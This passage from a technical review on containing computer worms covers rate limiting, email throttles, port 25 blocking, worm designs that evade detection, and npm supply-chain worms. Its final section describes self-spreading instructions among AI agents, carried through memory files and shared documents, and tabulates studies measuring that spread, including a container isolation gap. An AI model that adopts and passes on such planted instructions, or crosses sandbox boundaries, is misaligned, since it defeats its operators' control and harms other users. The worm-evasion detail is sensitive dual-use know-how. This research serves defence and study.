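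Moore and colleagues attribute the result to the 0.3% of paths between networks that the 100 providers left open. The open share of paths between machines was higher, at 1.1%, but even this is too small to explain the result if the open paths were spread evenly. A worm making 60 scans a second would then multiply only about 90-fold in a day, far too little to reach 10% of 338,652 machines from a few initial infections.

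Even with every network filtering at its borders, 0.7% of paths between machines stayed open, presumably because both machines were in the same network. These open paths were probably concentrated inside large networks. In a network with 5% of the vulnerable machines, the number of machines infected by a worm making 60 scans a second would double every 49 minutes without the worm sending anything through a filter.

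### Spread behind the edge

The limiter that Porras and colleagues tested has the same gap. It restricts only contacts with the outside, so a worm that gets into a network can spread to all the machines there without interference.

McDaniel, Sen and colleagues point out in *Enterprise Security* that an employee's laptop can carry a worm into a company network that has no internet connection. A participant in the network operators' thread raised a similar problem for providers that try to act as a firewall for their customers, because laptops connect to several networks.

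In the earlier example, an organisation has 65,536 addresses and 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm aims half of its scans at those addresses. At Code Red's six scans a second, an infected machine finds a new victim inside the organisation every 85 seconds. The worm would infect half of the 256 machines in about eight minutes, even if a device at the network edge blocked every scan to the outside.

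A company can reduce this spread by dividing its network into partitions and limiting contacts between them. Suppose the company has 16 equal partitions, each with 16 vulnerable machines, and blocks any machine that has made ten contacts outside its own partition. About half of these contacts go to other partitions, and each has a 1 in 256 chance of infecting a machine there. An infected machine therefore infects an average of 0.019 machines in other partitions before it is blocked.

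The worm can still take over all 16 machines in its own partition. Together they start about 0.3 new outbreaks in other partitions (16 × 0.019). This number works like R, but for partitions instead of machines. Because it is well below 1, the worm would reach only 1.4 partitions on average. With four partitions of 64 machines each, the number would be 1.07 and the worm could spread through the whole organisation, so partitions must be both small and well guarded.

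*A Firewall Network System for Worm Defense in Enterprise Networks* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2004) proposes a design of this kind, with internal firewalls that divide a company's network into many isolated parts. According to a bibliography from the research institute SRI, Carrier, Jeyaraman and Sellke simulated Code Red II and Nimda on different company networks and found that the network's layout alone could slow a scanning worm.

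Carrier and colleagues also tested devices like LaBrea, a program that answers scans of unused addresses and keeps the connections open, so the worm's threads get stuck waiting. Moore and colleagues consider its effect uncertain, and note that a worm can avoid the trap by starting new connections without waiting for earlier ones.

McDaniel and colleagues went further and treated each machine almost as its own partition. They recorded eleven weeks of traffic at one site of a company with more than 50,000 users, and focused on 150 machines that were active throughout. From past traffic they built a profile of each machine, listing which internal servers it contacted and on which ports. The machine could make the contacts in its profile freely, but others only at a limited rate. The profile works much like the throttle's working set, but covers weeks instead of seconds.

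Some programs agree on a new port number each time they connect, so a strict profile would treat their normal connections as new. If the profile ignores port numbers, a worm can reach every server that the machine has used before, on any port. McDaniel and colleagues considered that unacceptable, so they used a clustering method to separate fixed ports from temporary ones, and relaxed the rules only for pairs of machines that had used temporary ports. With a fairly lenient rate limit for other contacts, the profiles kept simulated worms contained without significantly disrupting normal work.

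They recommend enforcing such limits on the machine itself or on the switch next to it. A limit further away would act too late to prevent the congestion Slammer caused on local networks. A company also has better reasons than a home user to pay for outgoing limits, because it owns both the machines being slowed down and the machines being protected.

### What a limiter can observe

A limiter on the machine can also use information about which program is sending traffic. A router would have to infer this from the traffic alone. *Containment of Network Worms via Per-Process Rate-Limiting* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2008) proposes limiting each program separately, which could slow a worm without delaying the web browser on the same machine.

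Placement also matters for limits based on name lookups, the most accurate kind that Wong, Bielski and colleagues tested in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (2005). Such a limiter must check whether an earlier lookup returned the address of each new contact. A limiter on the machine itself can record both the lookup and the contact. One at the edge of a network may miss the lookups, because many organisations run their own name server inside the network. A backbone router would often carry the connection but not the lookup.

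HP's researchers knew that a worm could still disable a limiter on the host. Jamil and Chen add that most machines have no central administrator who could install limiters on all of them. A provider could instead cover many machines by changing a single router.

| Placement | What a limiter there can observe | Coverage needed | Who bears the cost of errors | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | All connections and lookups, and the program behind them | Nearly all vulnerable machines | The machine's user | Owners, or the maker of the operating system |
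| Internal partitions | Contacts between partitions, but not within them | Every boundary, with few vulnerable machines in each partition | Staff who use internal services | The company, largely for its own benefit |
| Network edge, outgoing | Contacts with the outside, but not internal spread | Nearly all networks | The network's own users | Each network's operator, mainly for others |
| Network edge, both directions | The same, plus incoming scans from many sources | One network can gain on its own, if its limit starts early | Its users and outsiders who contact them | Each network's operator, partly for its own benefit |
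| Backbone | Traffic between networks, but only part of each machine's contacts | 20 to 40 of the largest providers for Code Red, and more than the largest 100 for much faster worms | Customers of many networks | Large providers acting together |

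## Email worms: sending limits and port 25 blocking

A mass-mailing worm emails copies of itself to addresses it finds on the infected machine. ILoveYou took addresses from the owner's address book, and Klez spread between people who had recently exchanged email (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004, *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*). Most of these addresses belong to real people, so the infected machine produces few of the failed contacts that reveal a random scanner.

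An email worm usually can't spread further until someone opens the message, which may take hours. Its speed therefore depends more on how often people read their email than on how fast it can send copies.

Suppose each infected machine mails a worm to 200 people and 2% of them run the attachment. The reproduction number R is then 4, and a limit would have to stop each machine after 50 recipients to bring R down to 1. The equivalent limit for Code Red was almost 12,000 IP addresses.

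### Sobig.F and MyDoom

Sobig.F spread in August 2003 and MyDoom in January 2004. Estimates of their share of email vary widely. Bassill's *Bagle and MyDoom* puts MyDoom at one in twelve emails worldwide at its peak and Sobig.F at one in seventeen, or about 6%. But Internet News' *Sobig 'Carpet Bombs' the Internet* reported that three security experts put Sobig.F's peak at 70% or more of all email. Security companies probably based these figures on the mail their own filters handled, which differed from company to company.

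Records from a single server are more reliable, though they describe only one site. In *Mail server load* (2003), a mailing-list thread about the PostgreSQL database project's server, an administrator posted the virus filter's totals for 20 August. The filter had caught 12,289 infected messages, compared with 938 three days earlier, a normal day. Infected messages made up 47% of all messages, up from 18%. The timing fits Sobig.F, but the totals don't separate one worm from another.

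The number of messages that passed the filter also tripled. Many may have been bounces, which Internet News described as a large part of the extra traffic. In the same article, an analyst at the anti-virus company Sophos said Sobig.F spread quickly at first because its author had distributed it like spam.

### Counting recipients instead of connections

An office computer normally sends all its outgoing email through one mail server. The original virus throttle soon treats that server as a familiar address, so a worm could email a hundred strangers without triggering the throttle.

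Williamson's solution was to count the recipients of each message. Williamson, Griffin and Norman (2008), in *Propagation of viruses through an information technology network*, a patent that HP filed in 2003, give these typical settings:

1. If a message has one recipient, and that person is among the last four the user has written to, the throttle sends it at once.
2. If the recipient is new, the message joins a queue that releases one new recipient a minute. After a quiet minute, the user has one credit and can write to one new person without delay.
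3. Messages to several people have a separate allowance. It grows by one for each minute without such a message, up to 25, and returns to zero after one goes out. If the allowance is smaller than the number of recipients, the message waits.
4. If the queue becomes too long or grows too quickly, the throttle raises an alarm.

HP had found earlier that email needed a longer list of recent contacts than web browsing, yet this list is one entry shorter than the one for web traffic. It can be shorter because group messages have a separate allowance. Without that allowance, ordinary group messages would require a long list and many credits, which a worm could use to reach many people before the throttle reacted.

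With these settings, if someone returns from lunch and writes to three new people, the second message would be delayed by about a minute and the third by two, which few people would notice. Group messages can wait much longer. If a user sends two messages in a row to 20 people each, the second waits 20 minutes. A newsletter to 250 people would have to go out in batches over three and three-quarter hours.

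A worm that sent one message a second to new people would have ten messages waiting after about 11 seconds. If the alarm went off at that point and the server blocked the account, only one or two copies would have left. But the worm could address one message to 25 people, and all of them would receive it immediately if the allowance was full. R would then stay below 1 only if fewer than about 4% of recipients became infected. A worm that sent one message a minute would never build up a queue and could reach 1,440 people a day.

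Williamson tested the email throttle with real viruses in *Design, implementation and test of an email virus throttle* (2003). He concluded that it quickly slowed and stopped their traffic without affecting normal email. The patent recommends running the throttle on the mail server, where a worm on the user's computer can't switch it off. In June 2004, Nazario released *vthrottle*, a version for Sendmail, a widely used mail server program. It included a whitelist for users who needed to send more email.

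Berkman (2003) preferred quotas that block excess email instead of queuing it. When email is refused, the sender learns immediately that something is wrong. If a worm's messages are queued, they will eventually go out unless someone deletes them. But a queue does much less harm if the alarm was false.

Protecting only the best-connected users wouldn't be enough. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that to prevent an epidemic, administrators would have to immunise the best-connected 10% of users in one university's network of address books, and 87% in a company department's network of people who had exchanged email. With a sending limit on every account, administrators don't have to guess which of these networks a worm will use.

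A detector can also learn each user's habits. *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behaviour* combined users' sending rates with the groups of people they usually wrote to. In tests on real email from 15 users with simulated viruses added, the method caught close to 99% of the viral messages and wrongly flagged 0.38% of emails with attachments. An organisation that sent 5,000 attachments a day would get 19 false alarms daily. A participant in *Rate Limiting?* (2005), a thread on a mailing list for mail server administrators, pointed out that such methods assume users won't suddenly start a mailing list or invite all their friends to a birthday party.

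### Instant messaging

A worm could spread faster by instant messaging than by email because a contact list shows who is online. *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures* (Mannan and van Oorschot, 2005) describes a simulation by the anti-virus company Symantec in which such a worm infected 500,000 machines in about 30 seconds. Each user had only three contacts, none shared with other users. Reaching that many machines takes about 12 generations of infection, so each lasted about 2.5 seconds, and a worm that had to wait for people to click could hardly spread that fast.

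In 2004 Williamson and Parry replaced the assumed contacts with the real contact lists of 710 users of a company messaging server. They found that a worm would spread more slowly and less completely on this network than Symantec had predicted, and that a throttle would reduce its effects further.

They also analysed 39,740 messages that 223 of these people had sent over 72 days. With a working set of five recent contacts, the throttle would have queued less than 10% of most users' messages. In their preferred version, the server delivers a message to a new contact immediately but adds an entry to the queue. It removes entries at a fixed rate. If more than about two accumulate, it blocks messages to new contacts until the user confirms the messages are genuine.

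Removing one entry a minute would be more convenient, but Williamson and Parry recommended one a day to restrict worms effectively. Mannan and van Oorschot thought this might be too strict for normal users. They also warned that a worm might confirm its own messages, or watch whom the user talks to and then write to the entire working set. With five familiar contacts and two new ones, the worm could reach seven people before the server blocked it. If more than one in seven became infected, R could exceed 1, although overlapping contact lists would reduce R.

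Mannan and van Oorschot also argued that the HP data came from unusually light users, who sent fewer than 2.5 messages a day each. They calculated an average of 334 for Eyeball Chat, a public service, by dividing the messages sent in an average 15-minute period by the number of users online and scaling the result up to 24 hours. The 334 therefore applies to someone who is online all day and night, so it isn't directly comparable to the HP figure. A person online for two hours would send about 28 messages, which is still 11 times the HP average.

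One proposed alternative was to limit only file transfers and messages with links, which were how most messaging worms spread. Eyeball's users sent one file for every 181 text messages, so a limit on files would rarely affect them. Another option was to make the sender solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. To avoid annoying users, the server could then exempt the sender for an hour, though a worm on the same machine could presumably spread during that hour too.

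Operators can also shut down the central server. Reuters did this in April 2005, taking its messaging service offline for several hours to stop a worm.

### Blocking port 25

A sending limit on the sender's mail server has no effect on a worm that bypasses that server. Many mass-mailing worms had their own mail engine, a small program that delivered messages directly to the recipients' mail servers. Mail servers accept email from one another on port 25, usually without a password.

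Internet providers can close this route by separating the delivery of email between servers from its submission by users:

1. The provider blocks outgoing connections to port 25 from customers' machines, so a worm's mail engine can't reach other people's mail servers.
2. The customer's email program connects to a submission server instead, on port 587 or 465, and logs in with a username and password.
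3. The submission server now knows which account sent each message. It can count the recipients, scan attachments and enforce a cap.
4. If it accepts the message, it delivers it to the recipient's mail server on port 25, which remains open to it.

The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body, recommends this arrangement in *Best Common Practices for Managing Port 25 for IP Networks* (2005, last updated August 2023). Three internet standards provide the technical basis: RFC 6409 for message submission, RFC 4954 for logging in, and RFC 8314 for encryption. Howard (2011) notes in *Outgoing SMTP Servers* that the US Federal Trade Commission and many other government bodies also endorsed port 25 blocking in 2005.

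M3AAWG also recommends blocking replies from port 25 to customers' machines. Otherwise, a spammer could forge a customer's address as the source of packets sent through another network. The customer's provider would carry only the replies, so blocking outgoing connections wouldn't stop the spam.

Providers have more reason to block port 25 than to limit scanning. If infected customers send a lot of spam, other mail systems may refuse all email from their provider. According to M3AAWG, a single support call can also cost the provider as much as the customer pays in a month, or more.

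### Did the block work?

M3AAWG says providers who adopted its recommendations reduced spam from their networks without losing an appreciable number of customers. It gives no figures and has promoted the policy since 2005. The claim about spam is plausible, because blocking port 25 cuts off any infected home computer that sends email directly.

The effect on worms is harder to judge. A machine behind the block can still be infected by an emailed worm, but the worm can't use its own mail engine to spread from there. So if R would otherwise be 4, the block would have to cover more than 75% of the machines that become infected to bring R below 1.

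Email worms became less common, but other causes may explain the decline. A review of the first quarter of 2005, which Mannan and van Oorschot cite, found fewer email worms and attributed the drop to better anti-virus products. M3AAWG didn't publish its recommendation until that year, so the recommendation can't have caused a decline that was already under way, though some providers may have blocked port 25 earlier.

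Some providers still don't block port 25. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, describes the port as a problem that has resurfaced since 2005 in *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet*. It also found mobile networks that left the port open, and many of those networks' addresses ended up on its lists. Spamhaus stresses that only the providers can fix this. For providers that can't block the port, M3AAWG's *Methods for Sharing Dynamic IP Address Space Information with Others* (2008) recommends publishing which addresses belong to ordinary customers, so that other mail servers can refuse direct email from them.

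### Exceptions and hijacked accounts

Blocking port 25 mainly inconveniences people who run their own mail servers at home or in a small business. M3AAWG recommends that providers exempt responsible customers, and suggests charging extra for the service. Each exemption leaves a machine that a worm could use to send email directly. Most other customers shouldn't notice the block, because webmail and ordinary email programs such as Outlook don't use port 25 to submit messages.

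Malware can also send email through the computer owner's account. In February 2005 a participant in *Time to check the rate limits on your mail servers*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, wrote that spammers were trying to make their programs use the same route as customers' email software. Blocking port 25 does not stop this, but the messages pass through a server that can identify the sending account, so the provider can limit or suspend that account.

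### Sending caps in 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, allows each mailbox 10,000 recipients in any 24-hour period. In April 2024, Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) announced an additional limit of 2,000 recipients outside the organisation. It was due to start in January 2025, but Microsoft repeatedly postponed it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Under the last timetable, it would apply to new customers from April 2026 and to existing ones from October.

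On 6 January 2026, Microsoft cancelled the external recipient limit. Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback* reports that customers had complained about operational problems and a lack of other ways to send bulk email. The 10,000-recipient limit stayed in place.

Microsoft also limits how many outside recipients a whole organisation can email. It is reducing this quota to 500 recipients a day for trial customers, with the changes taking effect between mid-September and November 2026 (*Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas*, 2026).

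The next table shows how many new infections one hijacked account could cause in a day at each of these limits, if 1% of recipients became infected. The last column gives the highest infection chance per recipient that would keep R at or below 1 if someone cleaned the account after a day.

| Limit | Recipients a day | New infections a day | Highest p with R ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online mailbox | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
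| Withdrawn limit on outside recipients | 2,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Email throttle, one new recipient a minute | 1,440 | 14 | 0.07% |
| Trial organisation, outside recipients | 500 | 5 | 0.2% |

These daily caps are much better suited to limiting spam than worms. To reach a million people in a day, a spammer needs 100 mailboxes at 10,000 recipients each, and would have needed 500 under the withdrawn limit. A worm that mails the 200 people in an address book would not reach any of the three Microsoft caps. The email throttle would probably catch it, because 200 new recipients within a few minutes would create a long queue.

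Some current mail software limits sending over shorter periods. Broadcom's *Understanding Maximum number of outbound recipients per sender in a specific time-frame* describes a setting in its email gateway for containing an outbreak or a compromised workstation. Once a sender reaches the limit, which might be two recipients a minute, the gateway defers that sender's next message but still delivers everyone else's. cPanel's *How to prevent spam with mail limiting features* describes an alert to the administrator based on the number of different recipients per hour, and a separate limit on the share of messages that fail or are deferred. The limit on failed and deferred messages should catch a spammer with an outdated address list more easily than a worm that uses a current address book.

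## Worms that rate-based defences miss

Nearly all the limits described so far depend on a sign such as a high rate of contacts or a high share of failures. An email worm with a current address book causes few failed deliveries, but it still sends messages to many people in a short time. A worm can avoid these signs, but it usually has to give up speed, reach or reliability.

### Scanning at a normal rate

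The network device that Weaver and colleagues designed forgives one failure a minute. If a random scanner keeps to that rate and 360,000 machines are vulnerable, its doubling time is

ln 2 × 2^32/360,000 ≈ 8,270 minutes, or 5.7 days

If an infected machine takes 8.3 days on average to infect another, the worm would need about 106 days to spread from one machine to half of its victims. Administrators would have time to act, but they would have to clean infected machines in less than 8.3 days on average to bring R, the number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, below 1. If they cleaned only 1.5% of infected machines a day, the pace at which the patched share rose after Code Red, R would be about 8.

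Slow scanning makes infected machines harder to notice in a network telescope's data, although it doesn't reduce the share of them that the telescope records. At this rate, 10,000 infected machines would send the San Diego telescope only about 1,500 scans an hour, among more than 3 billion other packets.

### Starting with a list of targets

A worm can avoid most failed contacts if it already knows where its victims are. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues considered a worm released with a prepared "hit-list" of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims. They mainly wanted to know how much faster such a worm would start, and found that it would work even if only 10% to 20% of the listed machines were vulnerable.

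A good list also removes most of the delay caused by contacting new addresses slowly. The next table assumes that each infected machine contacts one new address a minute and that 360,000 machines are vulnerable.

| Chance that a contact infects | Doubling time | Time from one machine to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11,930 (random scanning) | 5.7 days | 106 days |
| 1 in 100 | 69 min | 21 h |
| 1 in 10 | 6.9 min | 2.1 h |
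| 1 in 2 | 1.4 min | 26 min |

The worm in the last row would stay within the virus throttle's ceiling and still finish before most administrators had heard of it.

To get this speed, the attacker has to collect the list in advance. The list goes out of date as owners patch and replace their machines, and a worm that relies on it alone can't reach machines that aren't on it. The list may also contain honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders put online to attract attacks.

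A worm with a list of targets still contacts many machines it has never contacted before. Jung and colleagues designed RBS to catch such worms by timing these first contacts. They studied 22 ten-minute traffic records from inside a company network, with up to 652 active machines in each. About 40% of the gaps between a normal machine's first contacts were shorter than a second, so they considered a fixed limit of one new contact a second impractical. These short gaps averaged 261 milliseconds, or 3.83 contacts a second.

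RBS uses the same kind of sequential test as TRW. If a machine has made n first contacts in T seconds, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (λ1/λ0)^n × e^(−(λ1 − λ0)T)

where λ0 is the normal rate within a burst, 3.83 a second, and λ1 is the rate assumed for a worm. Like TRW, the test has no fixed time window. With λ1 at ten times λ0, RBS flagged machines after 6.6 first contacts on average, and can detect any machine that keeps up more than 15 a second. Setting λ1 to only twice λ0 lowers that rate to 5.5 a second, but detection then took 30 contacts and the test missed short bursts.

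Jung and colleagues also multiplied this ratio by TRW's, so that the result reflects both speed and failures. They tested the combination on 137 hours of traffic from the same company and 10.5 hours from a small internet provider.

| Detector | Targets missed, out of 14 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RBS alone | 2 | 33 |
| TRW alone | 7 | 8 |
| Alarm if either one triggers | 0 | 41 |
| Combined ratio | 2 | 15 |

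The combined test raised 0.07 false alarms an hour at the company and 0.57 at the provider, or about 1.6 and 14 a day. But only two of the 14 targets were infected machines, both with Code Red II. The others were scanners, web crawlers and printer-management programs that stood in for worms. Jung and colleagues also chose the test's settings using the same data.

They acknowledge that the combined test can't detect a worm if at least 70% of the addresses on its list are active and it makes no more than a few first contacts a second. Counting over longer periods might help, since even one new contact a second adds up to 3,600 machines in an hour. They also suggest slowing only the machines the test has flagged, which would spare most users the delays of a general throttle.

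The profiles that McDaniel and colleagues built for each machine would also slow such a worm, because most addresses on the attacker's list would not be among the machine's usual contacts.

### Following existing contacts

A profile of a machine's usual contacts is much less useful if the worm finds its next victims among them. Staniford and colleagues call a worm topological if it takes addresses from the infected machine, as email worms do. A defence may still detect such a worm if it contacts all of those addresses at once.

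A contagion worm starts no connections of its own. It waits until the user connects to another machine, or another machine connects to the user's, and then travels with the normal data. A monitor would record no extra destinations or failed connections, only slightly larger transfers. The worm is limited because it can spread only when people use their machines, and it needs a flaw in software at both ends of the connection.

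File-sharing programs meet the second condition easily, because every user runs the same program as both client and server. Staniford and colleagues examined a university's November 2001 traffic from KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, and found that about 5,800 university machines had successful connections with 9 million different outside addresses. If a worm had started on all the university's KaZaA machines and every connection had passed it on, it would have reached roughly 9 million machines within the month, even if none of the outside machines had infected any others.

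With onward infection, the worm could have spread much faster. Judging by the figures, each university machine exchanged data with at least 52 new addresses a day on average. If every user did the same and every contact led to an infection, the number of infected machines would double about every 20 minutes. Home users may have had far fewer contacts, and some of the 9 million addresses probably belonged to the same computers, but even at a tenth of that contact rate, the number would double in just over three hours. So a contagion worm isn't necessarily slow by human standards, although Staniford and colleagues expected it to spread more slowly than a fast scanner.

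Limits on new contacts have no effect on these worms, and a scan budget would have to be close to a single contact to stop them. A defender would need a monitor that can parse the program's protocol and recognise an abnormal request. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues knew of no such monitor for KaZaA. Software that checks a machine's files for unexpected changes might also reveal the infection.

### Spreading faster than anyone can respond

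A flash worm is released with a list of nearly all its victims and a plan for which copy infects which machines. Staniford and colleagues estimated in 2002 that such a worm could infect most of the vulnerable servers on the internet in under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues found this estimate far too cautious. They simulated a worm like Slammer with a list of one million vulnerable machines, using measured internet delays, which averaged 103 milliseconds one way.

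| | 95% infected | 99% infected |
|---|---|---|
| UDP | 0.51 s | 1.2 s |
| TCP | 1.3 s | 3.3 s |

The simulation assumed that the attacker could start from a machine able to send 750 megabits a second and choose other fast machines to help. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) notes that the result depends on such machines, but also finds that better scheduling could make the worm nearly twice as fast with the same bandwidth. Congestion wouldn't reveal the worm either, because the worm would need about 10 gigabits a second in total, while Slammer used 165 at its peak.

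In the fastest design, the first machine contacts more than 9,000 others directly. A virus throttle on that machine would stop the worm, but the attacker chooses where to start and can start from several machines. If each copy infects only two others, the worm would stay under any practical limit on individual machines, yet reach a million machines in 20 generations.

This makes the worm fragile, because one wrong address also protects every machine that the missing copy should have infected. The 2004 paper's formula implies that about 60% of the listed machines escape infection if 5% of the addresses are wrong, and nearly all escape if 20% are wrong. The fast design is much less sensitive. With 20% of the addresses wrong, 36% of the machines escape, and over half of those were never vulnerable. Redundancy can make the narrow design sturdier, but with 20% of the addresses wrong it still infects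 only about half of the machines it should.

Staniford and colleagues expected that a flash worm could be detected by honeypots, which would probably be on its list of targets, and by network monitors that look for the same content passing between many machines. But even a honeypot that recognised the worm immediately would have less than a second to warn everyone else. They concluded that networks would have to delay suspicious traffic until a detector could classify it. They thought the best immediate hope was to keep attackers from getting lists of vulnerable machines. As of 2004, nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild.

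### Detecting chains of infection

Each copy of a worm may behave almost normally, but together the copies leave a chain. Machine A contacts B, and soon afterwards B contacts C in the same way. Ellis, Aiken and colleagues (2006), in *Graph-based Worm Detection On Operational Enterprise Networks*, looked for these chains:

1. For each machine and port, the system records which other machines it contacts. These are its children.
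2. If a child contacts further machines on the same port, they become grandchildren, and so on.
3. The system raises an alarm if the resulting tree grows too large, too deep or too quickly within five minutes.

Normal traffic rarely forms such trees, because in most programs a client connects to a server and the chain ends there. For most ports, two grandchildren, or one within a minute, were enough to raise an alarm. The busiest ports, such as the one for Windows file sharing, needed much higher thresholds.

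The test used about a year of traffic from one office building with 300 to 600 machines online at a time. The system raised 3.1 false alarms a day, counting a cluster of related alerts as one. An internal security scanner and three servers that managed Windows logins caused many of these, and exempting them reduced the rate to 1.6 a day. Ellis and colleagues report that the published thresholds of Williamson's throttle and of one of Staniford's detectors produced an unacceptably high number of false alarms on the same traffic, but they don't give the number.

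The record contained no worms, so the detection rates are calculated. For Zotob, a Windows worm from 2005, Ellis and colleagues assumed 600 vulnerable machines on the network. The system would detect Zotob in 1.8 seconds on average, by which time the worm would have infected just under two machines, including the first. If every attempt had found a victim, detection would have taken about a third of a second, with around 50 machines infected, or 106 if the worm's author knew the thresholds. That is a good result against a worm with a target list, if an automatic response follows immediately.

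The method does not cover contagion worms or worms that spread through file-sharing programs, whose normal traffic also forms chains. It also misses worms that spread slowly enough to leave few grandchildren within five minutes. Ellis and colleagues argue that people would have time to deal with these slower worms. That is true of a random scanner, but if each copy had a good list of targets and infected one machine every five minutes, the worm would take over all 600 machines in about 46 minutes. A longer window would catch it but require higher thresholds to avoid more false alarms.

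### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

Since 2025, several worms have spread through npm, the GitHub-run registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of reusable code. Packages often depend on other packages, so installing one can download many more.

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for login credentials. If it found credentials for publishing on the npm registry, it released infected versions of the packages they gave access to. Other developers then downloaded those versions, so an infected machine didn't have to scan for victims. Its connections to npm and GitHub would look normal on a developer's machine.

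The signs of the attack appeared on GitHub and npm instead. According to Decipher (2025), stolen secrets appeared in a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. GitHub reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it learned of the attack on 14 September, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub was probably counting versions.

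A second wave followed in November. CyberScoop reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories in under 24 hours. Attackers began uploading the packages on a Friday, and Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido discovered them late on Sunday. The worm again left an obvious trace, since many of the repositories it created had the description "Shai Hulud: The Second Coming", as IT Pro noted. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) gives a later count of at least 700 packages and about 1,000 new repositories every half hour. A platform could easily detect such a burst, even though each infected machine contributed little to it.

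More worms followed in 2026. A February campaign used 19 packages, most with names similar to those of popular tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the malware stole some credentials within seconds but waited 48 to 96 hours before trying to spread, except on automated build servers, where it skipped the delay. The delay separates the infection from its visible effects, but it also gives defenders two to four days to remove the packages before developers' machines spread the malware. In March, another worm compromised nearly 50 packages, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two more waves in May and warns that the source code of one version is now public.

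The largest 2026 outbreak with published totals was ChainDrop, in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages. OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious releases, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites Aikido's count of at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions. Aikido found more packages but fewer versions than OpenNET, which a later count alone would not explain, so the sources probably counted differently. The worm started in keyv, which has 154 million weekly downloads and 1,703 dependent packages.

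### What the registry changed

GitHub first responded by restricting credentials. It announced that publishing tokens would expire after seven days, and promoted trusted publishing, in which a build service proves its identity to npm without a stored token. One reason for short lifetimes, according to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), is that attackers can keep stolen tokens and use them to start a new outbreak weeks or months later.

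GitHub has since listed further changes, several of which work by adding a delay or an approval step:

| Change in 2026 | Likely effect on a worm |
|---|---|
| Staged publishing, optional (May) | A person must approve each release, so stolen publishing credentials alone aren't enough |
| Install scripts off by default in npm version 12 (announced in June) | Fewer downloads lead to an infection |
| Important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after an email change or use of a recovery code (June) | The owner has time to recover a stolen account |
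| GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days before proposing a new version (July) | Longer generation interval |

The three-day wait resembles the virus throttle because it delays everything new, whether or not it is malicious, though security updates are exempt. The wait would barely have been long enough in November 2025, when more than two days passed between the first uploads and their discovery. It also doesn't protect a developer who installs the newest version by hand.

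ChainDrop spread after GitHub had announced all these changes. OpenNET reports that the first infected version of keyv went out through trusted publishing, with a valid certificate of origin. Such a certificate shows where a package was built, but not whether its code is safe. The worm also relied on an install script, so the new default presumably didn't protect the machines it infected. In September 2026, malware that researchers had already documented got past npm's scanning in four releases, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

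GitHub's list doesn't include a cap on how many packages an account can publish in an hour. A cap could slow a worm that releases hundreds of infected versions, although some projects legitimately update many packages at once. Automatic blocking would also need a very low false-positive rate. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub calculates that a rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. GitHub therefore has a person confirm each detection before it acts, which limits how quickly it can stop a worm.

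## Measuring how behaviour spreads among AI agents

Behaviour can spread among AI agents much as the npm worms spread among developers. One agent writes an instruction into a file or message, and another reads it during normal work, follows it and passes it on.

An agent is infected if it adopts an instruction, goal or practice from another agent and passes it on. An agent that reads the instruction but ignores it isn't infected, and one that follows it without passing it on ends that chain of transmission. The infection leaves the language model unchanged and exists only in the agent's current conversation or in files it reads later, so infected and healthy agents can run on the same model.

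Instructions can travel through direct messages, shared files and public message boards. An agent's memory, a file of notes it keeps between sessions, carries them from one task to the next. A shared file or a post on a board can keep infecting new readers as long as it stays available.

Some channels exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public setups for testing agents. One setup ran each task in its own container to keep tasks separate, but the researchers could still send data between containers because the containers joined the same network by default.

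### What the studies counted

Three other studies measured how far instructions or ideas spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed planted instructions through documents exchanged by simulated users. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents sent one another in messages. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying instruction on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents.

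| Study | Models | Agents | What counts as infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 12 in each of 36 simulations, 30 in each of three larger ones | The agent's memory contains the planted goal |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | Six, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | The agent's memory file clearly promotes the idea |
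| Zhang and colleagues | Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super, Kimi-K2.5 | Small groups, with chains of up to five hops | The agent stores the instruction, carries it out after a restart and sends it on |
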